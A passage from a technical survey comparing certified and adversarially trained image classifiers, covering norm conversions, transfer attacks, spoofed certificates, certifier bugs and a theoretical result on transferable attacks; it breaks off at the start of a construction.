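On ImageNet, the smoothed classifier of Carlini and colleagues has a certified accuracy of 54.3% at an ℓ2 radius of 1. An adversarially trained ResNet-50 has an accuracy of 34.96% under white-box attack at an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255. The certified model's higher, guaranteed accuracy doesn't show that it is more robust, because the ℓ∞ budget allows much larger changes.

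### Converting between norms

If an attacker changes all 150,528 values of an ImageNet picture by ε, the ℓ2 length of the change is ε × √150,528, or about 388ε. At ε = 4/255 that is 6.1, six times the certified radius. Some attacks do reach this length. De Palma and colleagues point out that a one-step attack that follows the signs of the gradient always ends at a corner of the ℓ∞ cube, where every value has moved by the full ε.

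In the other direction, an ℓ2 radius of 1 covers all ℓ∞ changes only up to 1/388, or 0.66/255, which is less than one brightness level in an ordinary 8-bit image. The 54.3% is therefore guaranteed only for ℓ∞ changes up to about a sixth of the ResNet-50's budget.

For CIFAR-10 the factor is only 55.4, so an ℓ∞ change of 8/255 has an ℓ2 length of at most 1.74. An ℓ2 radius of 1 covers ℓ∞ changes up to 4.6/255. Hu and colleagues certified LipNeXt on CIFAR-10 at ℓ2 radii up to 108/255, which covers ℓ∞ changes up to 1.95/255.

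Each kind of result can be converted in only one direction. A certificate for a set of changes also holds for any smaller set inside it, so certified accuracy still holds at smaller budgets. An attack that succeeds within a set also succeeds within any larger set that contains it, so accuracy under attack is an upper limit on accuracy at larger budgets. On ImageNet, these conversions don't give a budget at which the two results can be compared. The certified result at an ℓ2 radius of 1 converts to 0.66/255 in ℓ∞, which is below the attacked result's budget of 4/255. The attacked result converts to an ℓ2 radius of 6.1, which is above the certified radius of 1.

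Few measurements compare certified and adversarially trained models at equal budgets. When *PubDef* appeared in 2023, the only ℓ2 adversarially trained models on RobustBench were for CIFAR-10. Budgets also vary within the research on attacks. Djilani and colleagues list ten theories of why attacks transfer. The experiments supporting these theories used three different norms, with ℓ2 budgets ranging from 2/255 to 15.

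### Like with like

All budgets in the table are ℓ∞, and all results are percentages. The first three pairs and the first two rows at 8/255 come from Melis and colleagues. Each pair compares two models with the same seven-layer design, one trained adversarially and the other trained with AD-CERT to be certifiable. TinyImageNet is a set of small photographs in 200 classes. A dash means that the study did not report that figure.

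| Data and budget | Network | Clean | Certified | White-box attack | Transfer attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 0.3 | Seven-layer, adversarially trained | 99.4 | about 0 | 93.8 | – |
| Digits, 0.3 | Seven-layer, AD-CERT | 98.9 | 94.0 | 94.6 | – |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Seven-layer, adversarially trained | 46.8 | about 0 | 33.2 | – |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Seven-layer, AD-CERT | 40.1 | 28.2 | 31.1 | – |
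| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Seven-layer, adversarially trained | 88.7 | about 0 | 72.4 | – |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Seven-layer, AD-CERT | 79.2 | 65.1 | 68.4 | – |
| CIFAR-10, 1.95/255 | LipNeXt, converted from ℓ2 | 92.7 | 55.8 | – | – |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Seven-layer, adversarially trained | 73.6 | about 0 | 42.0 | – |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Seven-layer, AD-CERT | 53.7 | 35.8 | 36.7 | – |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | SortNet | 54.8 | 40.4 | – | – |
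| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | WideResNet, adversarially trained | 85.3 | – | – | 68.8 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | WideResNet, trained on public-model attacks | 96.1 | 0 | 0 | 88.6 |
| CIFAR-10, 24/255 | Seven-layer, adversarially trained | 40.0 | 0 | 15.1 | – |
| CIFAR-10, 24/255 | Seven-layer, IBP | 23.5 | 16.6 | 16.7 | – |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | ResNet-50, adversarially trained | 63.0 | – | 35.0 | about 54 |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | ResNet-50, trained on public-model attacks | 78.6 | 0 | 0 | 63.0 |
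| ImageNet, 4/255 | Swin-L, adversarially trained | about 80 | – | 59.6 | about 70 |

The low certified figures have different causes. "About 0" means α,β-CROWN verified none of the images it tried in the time allowed, which is weak evidence about the network's robustness. The adversarially trained network's 0 at 24/255 comes from interval bounds, the loosest method. The 0 for the networks trained on public-model attacks follows from the white-box result.

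Several entries are less certain than the rest. The 8/255 budget for *PubDef*'s CIFAR-10 rows assumes RobustBench's standard. The ResNet-50's 54% is the earlier estimate, not the published 36.2%. Swin-L's clean accuracy of about 80% is calculated from Djilani and colleagues' study, in which AutoAttack succeeded on 26.0% of images and left the model 59.56% accurate. The same calculation gives 62% for the ResNet-50, close to the measured 63.0%. Swin-L's 70% assumes the 12.55% success rate of BASES, which overstates the success of pure transfer attacks.

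On the handwritten-digit test set, the certified network has both the better guarantee and the better measured robustness. Its certified accuracy is 93.98%, while the adversarially trained network gets 93.83% under AutoAttack. The margin is only 15 images in 10,000, and another training run might reverse it, but the certified network loses only about half a percentage point of clean accuracy.

IBP also wins on CIFAR-10 at 24/255, but with a clean accuracy too low to be useful.

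At the usual perturbation budgets for photographs, adversarially trained models are more accurate than certified ones, both on clean images and under white-box attack. Under attack, the gap is two points on TinyImageNet and about five on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. SortNet's guaranteed accuracy of 40.4% is 1.6 points below the 42.0% of the adversarially trained seven-layer network, and about level with the 40.1% that De Palma and colleagues measured for theirs.

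Holding the network design fixed favours certification, though. A defender would compare the best available model of each kind, and De Palma and colleagues note that the gap between the best empirical and the best certified results, across all networks, is often wide. Seven-layer networks suit interval bounds, but adversarial training can use much larger ones. On ImageNet, moving from ResNet-50 to a Swin-L that also had far more pretraining and data augmentation raised white-box accuracy from 35.0% to 59.6%.

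### Transfer attacks on certified networks

The transfer column is empty for every certified network. Melis and colleagues and De Palma and colleagues tested theirs with AutoAttack, which had full access to the networks, and Hu and colleagues report no accuracy under attack for LipNeXt. Djilani and colleagues tested defended models, but none were certified. They cite a 2020 benchmark by Dong and colleagues that ran white-box and black-box attacks on several kinds of defence, including certified ones. That benchmark was published almost six years before LipNeXt and AD-CERT, so it cannot show how well current certified networks resist these attacks.

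This comparison would be the most direct evidence on whether certificates can replace adversarial training against an unknown surrogate, but it is missing for the largest and most accurate certified networks. One likely reason is that certified accuracy already gives a minimum for every attack within the budget, so testing a weaker attack seems pointless. But a defender choosing between two models also needs to know how far the certified model's accuracy would stay above that minimum under the weaker attack.

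A network's accuracy under the best transfer attack lies between its certified accuracy and its clean accuracy, because an attacker can always submit the original image. For AD-CERT at 8/255, the range is 35.8% to 53.7%. The adversarially trained WideResNet gets 68.8% right under the strongest of *PubDef*'s 264 attacks, which is more than any certified network in the table gets right at this budget without an attack. Adversarial training therefore gives higher accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 against attackers who use public models, whatever the result of a transfer test on the certified networks.

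That comparison involves a much larger network. In the seven-layer pair at 8/255, AutoAttack lowers the adversarially trained network's accuracy by 31.6 points from a clean accuracy 19.9 points above the certified network's. Transfer attacks would therefore have to do 63% of AutoAttack's damage to bring the adversarially trained network down to the certified network's clean accuracy. The threshold is 58% at 2/255, 49% on TinyImageNet and only 10% on digits.

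Djilani and colleagues' results suggest how much damage transfer attacks can do. With an adversarially trained surrogate, the best attack on the defended ResNet-18 did 28% of AutoAttack's damage. BASES, which also uses queries, did 48% on Swin-L. If small networks behave similarly, the adversarially trained network stays ahead on CIFAR-10 and, by a narrower margin, on TinyImageNet, even if transfer attacks never fool the certified network. The comparison on digits is too close to call. If transfer attacks do the same share of AutoAttack's damage to both networks, the certified one moves ahead when that share reaches about 42%.

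LipNeXt on CIFAR-10 is the case where a transfer test could change the verdict. Its clean accuracy of 92.7% is four points higher than that of the adversarially trained network at 2/255. Its accuracy under a transfer attack is unknown, but would lie between 55.8% and 92.7%. However, the two networks are badly matched because this LipNeXt has 512 million parameters and was also trained on generated images. A large adversarially trained network with the same data would also do better. A fair test would match model size and training data, and would include surrogates trained for certification, since defended surrogates work best against defended targets.

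### A break-even calculation

Among networks of the same design, training on public-model attacks gives the highest transfer accuracy in the table, but it gives no protection against a white-box attacker. Whether it beats adversarial training depends on how good the attacker's surrogate is. Let p be the probability that the surrogate is good enough for the attack to do as much damage as a white-box one. With probability 1 − p, the attacker has only public models.

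For a model that runs only on the owner's servers, p might be small, but it could be close to 1 for a model that ships inside a product, because attackers can extract the weights. *PubDef* cites work on Google's phishing-page filter and Tesla's Autopilot as examples of this risk.

The ImageNet figures for both defences appear to share a budget of 4/255. The expected accuracy on attacked images, in per cent, is then

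public-model defence: 63 × (1 − p) + 0 × p

adversarial training: 54 × (1 − p) + 35 × p

Let p be the probability that the attacker has a near-perfect surrogate. The certified model's accuracy on attacked images is 9 percentage points higher than the adversarially trained model's when p is 0, and 35 points lower when p is 1. Both models get 50% of attacked images right when p is 9/44, or about 20%. Adversarial training is the better choice when p is higher than that.

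The 54% is the least certain input. It assumes that transfer attacks break 14.4% of the images the ResNet-50 classifies correctly. If a wider search for surrogates raised that share to 20%, the break-even point would move to 26%. Using the published 36.2% would put the break-even point at 43%, but the 36.2% probably comes from a white-box attack.

Real attackers also fall between the two extremes. An attacker who can send 1,000 queries to the ImageNet models needs no surrogate. *PubDef* tested this case with the Square attack and measured an accuracy of 32.3% for its own defence and 57.6% for adversarial training. A service that cannot limit queries should therefore switch to adversarial training at a lower p.

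The public-model defence does better on unaltered images, however, classifying 15.6 points more of them correctly. Even if every attacker had a perfect surrogate, its average accuracy would be higher as long as fewer than about 31% of all images were attacks. Average accuracy is a reasonable guide for sorting holiday photographs, but a poor one for malware detection or identity checks, where one successful attack can do far more harm than many ordinary mistakes.

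The comparison so far is between two ResNet-50s. A defender who can run a larger network may not have to choose between the two kinds of training, because the adversarially trained Swin-L matches or beats the public-model ResNet-50 on all three measures: about 80% against 78.6% on clean images, about 70% against 63.0% under transfer, and 59.6% against 0% under white-box attack. The ResNet-50 is therefore not the better choice at any value of p. Part of the Swin-L's lead under transfer may be because Djilani and colleagues tried fewer combinations of surrogate and attack. And since *PubDef* trained only a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, a Swin-L trained on public-model attacks might restore the trade-off.

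### What a certified model would have to achieve

A certified model's guaranteed accuracy does not depend on p, so the model becomes more attractive as the attacker's surrogate becomes harder to predict. We can compare a hypothetical ImageNet model, certified at an ℓ∞ radius of 4/255, with the two ResNet-50s.

- With a certified accuracy above 35%, it would be certain to beat both against a perfect surrogate.
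- Above 50%, it would beat both whenever p is more than about 20%.
- Above 63%, it would beat both at any p.

These thresholds are conservative because the model's real accuracy under transfer would be higher than its certified accuracy. It might therefore win with a lower certified accuracy, but only a transfer test could confirm that. On unaltered images, it would need a clean accuracy of 63.0% to match adversarial training and 78.6% to match the public-model defence. Against Swin-L, the required certified accuracy rises to about 60% for a perfect surrogate and 70% for any surrogate, and the required clean accuracy rises to about 80%.

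No certified model in this comparison comes close to any of these figures. Randomized smoothing has the best ImageNet certificates, but even with 100,000 noisy copies per image, certifying 4/255 would require noise with σ of at least 1.6, and clean accuracy is already too low at σ = 1.0. LipNeXt certifies 22.4% of images at an ℓ2 radius of 1, a sixth of the radius required. Training with interval bounds gives certificates in the right norm, but its 28.2% on TinyImageNet is at a quarter of the budget, on a dataset with much smaller images and a fifth as many classes.

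Certified networks are closer to their targets on easier problems. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, a certified accuracy above 72.4% would guarantee that a network beats the adversarially trained seven-layer network. Kaulen's competition network reaches 66.0%, and it would also need about five more points of clean accuracy to match the adversarially trained one. On digits at 0.3, AD-CERT has passed the corresponding threshold for a perfect surrogate. It has not passed the threshold for a weak surrogate, against which the adversarially trained network could still get up to 99.4% right.

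## Attacks outside the certified set and errors in certificates

The comparison so far assumes that the defender knows which kinds of change to guard against and that only the attacker's surrogate model is unknown. If the kind of change is also unknown, the certificate may not cover the attack. A certificate can also fail within its radius if the software that computes it has a bug.

### Why a norm ball leaves out everyday changes

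A certificate cannot rule out errors outside the certified ball, because two classifiers that agree on every image inside the ball can still disagree on every image outside it.

Many harmless-looking changes fall outside the certified ball. Brightening every value in a 224 by 224 colour picture by one step out of 255 is invisible, but the change has an ℓ2 length of 1.52, and few ImageNet classifiers have useful certified accuracy even at a radius of 1. A sticker of 50 by 50 pixels covers 5% of the picture, and if it changes each value under it by half the full range, the change has an ℓ2 length of 43. Rotating the picture by a few degrees moves most of its edges, and each moved edge can change some values by nearly the full range.

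Certifying in several norms helps only a little. According to *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025), Croce and Hein showed in 2020 that certificates in the ℓ1 norm (the sum of the sizes of all the changes) and the ℓ∞ norm together give a certificate in every ℓp norm. The sticker is still far too large for any of these certificates. Models adversarially trained against ℓ∞ attacks also remain vulnerable to attacks in other norms, according to the survey *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021).

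### Attacks that nobody trained for

The standard test of this weakness is ImageNet-UA, a set of attacks that defenders must not use in training. *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) introduced it, and Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues published a heavily revised version under the same title in 2023.

The 2023 version has eight main attacks. One warps the picture, one adds snowflakes, one overlays wood-like rings, and others imitate compression artefacts or low resolution. Each attack has settings, such as the brightness of every snowflake, and PGD searches for the settings that do the most damage. The budget limits the settings instead of the pixel values. The attacker has full access to the target model, whose score is its average accuracy under the eight attacks. Kaufmann and colleagues tested with human viewers whether the pictures kept their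 meaning.

The table gives some of their ImageNet results in per cent.

| Network | Training | Clean | ℓ∞ attack, 4/255 | Unforeseen attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Ordinary | 76.1 | 0.0 | 1.6 |
| ResNet-50 | Adversarial, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 54.5 | 38.9 | 10.0 |
| ResNet-50 | Adversarial, ℓ2 5 | 56.1 | 34.1 | 13.9 |
| ViT-base | Adversarial, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 76.8 | 57.1 | 25.8 |
| ConvNeXt-V2-large | Ordinary, with extra data | 87.3 | 0.0 | 19.2 |
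| DINOv2 ViT-large | Large-scale pretraining | 86.1 | 15.3 | 27.7 |

Adversarial training therefore gives limited protection against unfamiliar attacks. The ResNet-50 trained in the ℓ2 norm did better on average than the one trained in the ℓ∞ norm, although most research uses ℓ∞. Accuracy also varied widely between attacks. The ℓ2-trained network kept 39.7% accuracy under the compression attack and 0.3% under one that overlays coloured polygons.

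DINOv2, a transformer pretrained on a very large set of unlabelled images, had the best score without any adversarial training. Its results show that a model can do relatively well on unforeseen attacks and badly on ℓ∞ ones. They do not show that pretraining is better than adversarial training, because DINOv2 is larger than the adversarially trained ViT-base.

Raising the training budget for one norm may eventually reduce robustness to unforeseen attacks. In the 2019 version, which used 100 ImageNet classes, different attacks and a different score, Kang and colleagues raised the ℓ∞ training budget from 4 to 32 brightness steps. The score on unforeseen attacks fell from 42.3 to 31.8, still well above the 14.0 of an undefended network. More varied training works better. On CIFAR-10, Kaufmann and colleagues combined ℓ∞ adversarial training at 8/255 with PixMix, which blends training pictures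 with fractals and similar patterns. This raised accuracy under unforeseen attacks from 41.4% to 47.4% and also improved clean accuracy.

These figures come from white-box attacks. The attacks also transfer between models, so an attacker who has only a surrogate model can use them, presumably with less success.

The main results include no certified network, so they cannot settle how the two kinds of defence compare. Two studies tested smoothed classifiers on unfamiliar images without an attacker. *Certified Adversarial Defenses Meet Out-of-Distribution Corruptions* (2021) found that they failed on types of image corruption absent from their training. *Generalizability of Adversarial Robustness Under Distribution Shifts* (2022) certified a ResNet-50 on a style of image absent from its training, and the average certified radius for pixel changes fell by only about 6%. A change of style is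 a different problem from image corruption, and neither result predicts what happens when an attacker searches for the worst-case input.

### Certificates for patches and geometric changes

A defender may be able to certify against an attacker's change that is described by something other than a norm. The most successful case is patches, where the attacker may put anything inside a small square anywhere in the picture, and the defender assumes only the square's maximum size.

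PatchCleanser, which Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal published in 2021, uses a set of masks such that any permitted patch lies completely under at least one of them. It works with an ordinary classifier and proceeds as follows:

1. Classify the picture under each mask in turn. If all the labels agree, return that label.
2. If they disagree, take each mask that gave a minority label and classify the picture again with every possible second mask added.
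3. If some minority label stays the same under all the second masks, return it. Otherwise return the majority label.

The result is certain to be right if the classifier labels the clean picture correctly under every pair of masks. In step 1, one mask hides the patch and gives the right label, so a unanimous label must be right. In step 2, a wrong label cannot survive, because one of the second masks hides the patch and restores the right label. If the right label is in the minority, it survives under the mask that hid the patch in step 1.

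On ImageNet, PatchCleanser had a clean accuracy of 83.9% and a certified accuracy of 62.1% against a square patch covering 2% of the picture, about 32 by 32 pixels. No certified ImageNet model comes close to that certified accuracy at an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255. The attacker can change the pixels inside the patch completely, but the proof relies on the other 98% of the picture being untouched.

Researchers have adapted randomized smoothing to geometric changes. The defender adds random noise to a parameter such as the rotation angle, instead of to the pixels, and certifies a range of angles.

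Brightness is the simplest example. Suppose the defender adds one random number, with a standard deviation of 0.2, to all the pixel values of each copy, and 90% of the copies get the same label. The usual formula gives a radius of 0.2 × 1.28, about 0.26. A uniform brightness change of up to 65 steps out of 255 then cannot alter the label, provided it pushes no value past black or white. On a 224 by 224 colour picture, such a change has an ℓ2 length of about 99. The certificate can cover such a large change because the attacker controls one number instead of 150,528, so the √d that shrinks ℓ∞ certificates does not arise.

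Rotation is harder to certify because a computer has to interpolate between pixels when it rotates a picture. A turn of 10 degrees followed by one of 20 therefore does not give exactly the same picture as a turn of 30, and the certifier has to bound that error. TSS, a 2021 method by Linyi Li and colleagues, certified 30.4% accuracy on ImageNet against any rotation of up to 30 degrees in either direction. *General Lipschitz* (2023) extends smoothing to combinations of transformations, provided that applying two in a row equals applying one with different settings. It reports certified accuracy comparable to the best earlier methods.

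Each of these certificates covers only a single family of changes or a stated combination. PatchCleanser's guarantee, for instance, lapses if the attacker's sticker is larger than the defender assumed. Extending a certificate requires a new proof. Adversarial training is more adaptable, because a defender who learns of a new kind of attack can train on it as soon as somebody can compute it. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* studies how to fine-tune a model on new attack types as they appear.

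### Certificates for wrong labels

An attacker who leaves the certified ball can cause an error and may also obtain a certificate for the altered picture's wrong label, sometimes with a large radius, as in the earlier example of a cat certified as a dog. Researchers call this a spoofed certificate, although the certificate itself is true.

*Breaking certified defenses* (Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein, 2020) demonstrated this with smooth changes of large norm that mostly lightened or darkened parts of the image. Against randomized smoothing, one version of the attack succeeded on every image for which the classifier did not abstain. The table shows the average certified ℓ2 radius for natural images and for attacked, mislabelled ones.

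| Data and noise level | Natural pictures | Attacked pictures |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, σ = 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| CIFAR-10, σ = 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| CIFAR-10, σ = 1.0 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| ImageNet, σ = 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| ImageNet, σ = 0.5 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| ImageNet, σ = 1.0 | 1.04 | 0.64 |

Ghiasi and colleagues write that the spoofed radii are larger on average than the natural ones, but on ImageNet this is true only at the lowest noise level, where the difference is small. This may be partly because they tried only ten of the 999 wrong labels for ImageNet to save computation. The spoofed and natural radii overlap too much for a defender to identify attacked images from their certificates.

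Networks trained with interval bounds did no better. On CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, eight large networks gave a certified correct label to an average of 28.8% of natural images and a certified wrong label to 32.7% of attacked images.

These attacks needed large changes. In *Certified but Fooled! Breaking Certified Defences with Ghost Certificates* (AAAI 2026), Vo, Haq and colleagues got similar results with smaller changes by altering only the regions that matter most to the classifier. In one example, the original picture had a certified radius of 0.40. The earlier attack needed a change of ℓ2 length 13.3 to get a radius of 1.14 for a wrong label, while the new attack got a radius of 1.23 with a change of length 4.

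They tested three smoothed defences on ImageNet, using 100 correctly classified pictures for each setting and changes with ℓ2 lengths from 2 to 10. Against a vote among three networks with σ = 0.25, the new attack succeeded almost every time and the earlier one about 40% of the time. When the attacker had to obtain one particular wrong label, the new attack succeeded over 80% of the time and the earlier one just over 20%. DensePure, the diffusion-based defence, was the most robust, but the attack still succeeded on 30% to 100% of pictures, depending on the size of the change. Failed attempts could also help an attacker by making the model abstain. A single smoothed network with σ = 0.5 abstained on 84% of pictures when attacked with changes of length 2 aimed at a particular label.

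Viewers judged the new attack's pictures more natural than the earlier attack's in 58% to 74% of comparisons. Both pictures in each comparison were altered, so this does not show that either would have looked normal to viewers.

The ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 used to test adversarially trained ImageNet models allows changes with ℓ2 lengths of up to 6.1. The ghost-certificate attack's changes are often within that length, although they are concentrated and so can exceed 4/255 on individual pixels. They fall outside the certified set mainly because certified ℓ2 radii on ImageNet are small.

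Both teams computed their attacks with full access to the target, and Vo and colleagues also assumed that the attacker knew the noise level. Neither team tested attacks computed on a surrogate, so these experiments don't show how often a spoofed certificate transfers. There is some reason to expect transfer, because an attack transfers better when it moves the image well past the surrogate's decision boundary, and an image with a large spoofed radius is by definition far past it. An attacker could train a smoothed surrogate to produce such images.

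### What a published radius gives away

Certificates can also help an attacker who wants the smallest possible change. Cullen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Et Tu Certifications*, built an attack that uses the certified radius to choose its steps. While the label is still correct, no picture within that radius will be mislabelled, so the attacker can search beyond it. Once the label is wrong, the attacker uses the wrong label's certificate to determine how far to move back towards the original picture without losing the error.

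On CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.5, this attack succeeded on 91% of pictures with a median ℓ2 change of 0.83, and PGD succeeded on 92% with a median of 0.92. The new attack found the smallest change of the five attacks tested on 87% of pictures, in about a quarter of PGD's time. On ImageNet the gap between the medians was larger, at 1.14 for the new attack and 2.05 for PGD, but these medians cover only successful attacks. The new attack succeeded on 63% of ImageNet pictures and PGD on 82%, so the new attack's median may exclude harder pictures that PGD's includes.

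The proposed remedy is to return only the label. Hiding the radius is not enough if the service publishes the label probabilities, because anyone who knows σ can compute the radius from them. A guess at σ that was 50% too high still helped the attacker in some settings. If the service declines to answer when the radius is below a threshold, each refusal also reveals that the radius is below it.

Keeping certificates secret does not protect against an attacker who has the model, as the attacker did in most of these experiments, because that attacker can compute them. Cullen and colleagues accept that a determined attacker could also build a surrogate, with more effort. A transfer attacker doesn't need the target's published radii, because they can certify the surrogate and use its radii, although these guarantee nothing about the target.

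### Rounding errors

Unlike the attacks described so far, rounding errors can make a certificate false. In standard double-precision arithmetic, for example, 0.1 + 0.2 gives slightly more than 0.3. If a certifier returned that sum as a radius when the true value was 0.3, it would certify some images just outside the true radius, which the proof does not cover.

Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, searched for adversarial examples in that shell. For a linear classifier, the exact radius is the absolute value of the score divided by the length of the weight vector, so in theory the search should always fail. It succeeded on over half the inputs for random linear classifiers, on up to 23% for a linear classifier of handwritten digits, and on up to 15% for a small neural network certified by bound propagation. These rates count an attack as successful if the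 length of the perturbation, computed in ordinary floating-point arithmetic, is within the radius. Under a stricter measurement that also allows for rounding errors in that length, the rates were lower but still above zero.

Subtracting a small safety margin from every radius does not reliably fix the problem, because the rounding error grows with the number of features and operations. The error ranged from about 10⁻¹³ to 10³ across models, and Jin and colleagues still found attacks within some radii after subtracting 0.1. They recommend interval arithmetic, which stores a lower and an upper bound for each number, rounding the lower bound down and the upper bound up. The certifier then reports the lower bound on the radius.

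For most defenders this is a small risk. The attack needs full access to both the model and the certifier, and it often depends on differences around the thirteenth decimal place. Pixel values in an ordinary 8-bit image can only change in steps of 0.004. A transfer attacker also cannot see the target model, so they have no way to work out such precise changes.

### Faults in a Lipschitz certifier

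Ordinary programming mistakes can do more damage. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, found three faults in a widely cited certifier that Leino, Wang and Fredrikson released in 2021. The certifier relies on the product of bounds on the layers' Lipschitz constants.

The first fault was in the calculation of those bounds. The program repeatedly rescales a vector to length 1, and it added 10⁻⁹ to the length to avoid dividing by zero. When a layer's weights are very small, that addition is large enough to make the bound too low. Tobler and colleagues took an ordinary digit classifier and repeatedly halved the weights of one layer while doubling those of the next, which leaves the network's answers essentially unchanged. The certifier then reported a certified accuracy of 98.42% at an ℓ2 radius of 1.58. Among the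 10,000 test images, they found 8,682 that were certified at that radius but had adversarial examples within it.

The second fault was that the program certified the answer at any radius when all the scores were equal, although such an input lies exactly on the decision boundary. The third was a rounding error that reduced the bound for a network with extremely small weights to zero, so every answer appeared safe against every change.

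An attacker who has only a surrogate can make little use of these faults. The first and third require the attacker to influence the model's weights, for instance by publishing a model that others download. The second requires an input that produces exactly equal scores on the target, and Tobler and colleagues found such inputs by using the target's gradients. The faults pose a larger danger to a buyer who trusts a supplier's certified accuracy.

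In response, they wrote a new certifier in Dafny, a programming language whose verifier checks a mathematical proof that the code meets its specification. The Lean proofs by Sun and colleagues check the theorem but not the program that applies it. The new certifier calculates with exact fractions. It also replaces the old method of estimating how far a matrix can stretch a vector. That method approaches the true value from below, so it would be unsafe even without the bug.

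The replacement, Gram iteration, approaches the true value from above. It multiplies the matrix by its own transpose, then does the same to the result, for n rounds in total. It then takes the square root of the sum of the squared entries, and the 2ⁿ-th root of that. For a matrix that doubles one coordinate and leaves another unchanged, the true value is 2. Gram iteration gives 2.236 with no rounds, 2.031 after one and 2.001 after two. Because the estimate is never too low, stopping early weakens the certificate without making it false.

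The verified certifier lost almost no accuracy compared with the unverified one. On handwritten digits at an ℓ2 radius of 0.3, it certified 95.40% of images as both correct and robust, 0.01 percentage points less than the unverified certifier. On CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.141 (essentially the standard 36/255), it certified 35.95%, 0.22 percentage points less. Checking one answer takes about 8 milliseconds, but computing the bounds for the CIFAR-10 network took 19 hours on a laptop.

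A defender currently has to choose between a strong network and a certificate whose calculation has been fully checked. The verified certifier handles only fully connected ReLU networks without bias terms, and its CIFAR-10 network has a clean accuracy of 57.7%. LipNeXt reaches a certified accuracy of 73.2% at practically the same radius, but without a verified certifier.

The check also covers only the certifier. The specification describes a network that uses exact arithmetic, but the deployed network still uses floating-point arithmetic, so the gap that Szász and colleagues identified remains. Tobler and colleagues leave closing it to future work.

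## What computational theory proves about attacks that fool every model

The certificates described so far hold even against attackers with unlimited computing power, but only for a stated set of changes. Cryptographers, by contrast, call an encryption scheme "provably secure" if no attacker with a realistic amount of computation can break it, assuming that some mathematical problem is hard. Trying every key would work but take far too long. A classifier with this kind of security would need no norm ball, because the guarantee would cover any input the attacker could find with limited computation.

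Głuch, Nagarajan and colleagues (2024) use this approach in *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* to ask whether an attack could fool every model that a defender has enough compute to train.

### A game between two players

Głuch and colleagues define a learning task as a source of inputs and a rule that gives each input its correct label, 0 or 1. Two players, Alice and Bob, can draw labelled examples but do not know the rule. Each has a computing budget, counted in logic gates, that must also cover training. Alice sends Bob a batch of inputs to label. The framework has three possible outcomes.

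A watermark helps a model's owner recognise stolen copies. The owner plants secret errors in the model and later tests suspect models on the inputs that trigger them. A thief who lacks the compute to train a new model will repeat the errors, while someone who trained a model independently will answer correctly. An adversarial defence is a model with an alarm that sounds on any batch of inputs where the model makes more than a few errors. A transferable attack is a batch that looks like normal data but causes too many errors in every model within the defender's compute limit. The attacker prepares it without seeing the defender's model.

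In the formal versions, err(f) is the share of normal inputs that a model f mislabels, and err(x, y) is the share of Bob's answers y to a batch x that are wrong. Each condition must hold with a stated probability.

- Watermark: Alice produces a model f with err(f) ≤ ε and a batch x. A Bob with her budget who trains his own model can reach err(x, y) ≤ 2ε. Every Bob with a smaller budget who receives f and x has err(x, y) > 2ε and cannot tell x from a normal batch.
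- Adversarial defence: Bob produces a model f with err(f) ≤ ε and shows it to Alice, who replies with x. He raises no alarm on a normal batch. Whatever Alice does within her budget, either err(x, f(x)) ≤ 7ε or he raises the alarm.
- Transferable attack: Alice produces only x. Every Bob within his budget has err(x, y) > 2ε and cannot tell x from a normal batch.

(Here ε is an error rate, not a perturbation budget.)

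### Why at least one of the three exists

Głuch and colleagues prove that for every task the players have the computing power to learn, there is a watermark, an adversarial defence or a transferable attack. Their proof uses a game in which Alice submits a model and a batch of questions, and a coin toss decides whether Bob receives her questions or normal ones. Bob scores on her questions if he answers well or flags them, but on normal questions he must answer well without flagging them. He also scores if her model is inaccurate. Only finitely many circuits fit within a given computational limit, so both players have a best random mix of circuits, and the game has a fixed value.

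If Bob's expected score is at least 19/24, his strategy gives him a defence. He trains a model and runs his game strategy on each batch. He raises the alarm if the strategy does, or if the strategy's answers differ from his model's on more than 3ε of the questions. If his expected score is lower, Alice has questions that he can neither answer reliably nor recognise. These questions give her a watermark if somebody with her larger budget could answer them after training from scratch, and a transferable attack otherwise.

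The budgets in the theorem follow from the size of these mixes. There are at most about 2^(3T log T) circuits of size T, and the number of circuits a near-optimal mix needs is only about the logarithm of that. A player must therefore store roughly T log T circuits of size T, which takes about T² gates, ignoring logarithms. Głuch and colleagues conclude, as a rule of thumb, that a defender with budget T² can build a defence against an attacker with budget T whenever such a defence exists.

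The theorem supports a slightly weaker rule, because it guarantees a defence with that much computation only if the task has neither a watermark nor a transferable attack. T² is also a lot of computation. If the attacker runs a processor for one second at 10¹⁵ operations per second, the same processor would need about 32 million years to perform T² operations. A particular task may need far less, but the proof gives no practical way to find the defence.

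The probabilities in the theorem are weak too. The defence may raise a false alarm on 11 of every 24 normal batches and miss 11 of every 24 attacks. Tossing a coin to decide on the alarm would give 12 of 24 for each. The transferable attack has to succeed only one time in eight, and Bob's alarm rate may differ between attacks and normal batches by up to 40 percentage points. On some tasks, Alice could meet that standard by sending a normal batch four times out of five and otherwise sending inputs so strange that nobody could know their labels. (The proof also shows that the attack is undetectable only to a Bob with budget T, although the theorem states it for T².)

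### A task built from encryption

Głuch and colleagues constructed a task on which a much stronger attack exists. The inputs are points on a circle, and a hidden line through the centre separates the two labels. Half of the examples are ordinary labelled points, and the other half are encrypted points with encrypted labels.

The encryption is fully homomorphic, so anyone can compute on the encrypted data without the secret key. Bob can learn the line from the ordinary examples and then apply his classifier to an encrypted point. This gives him an encrypted label, which is a valid answer, although he never learns which point he labelled.

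Alice builds her attack as follows:

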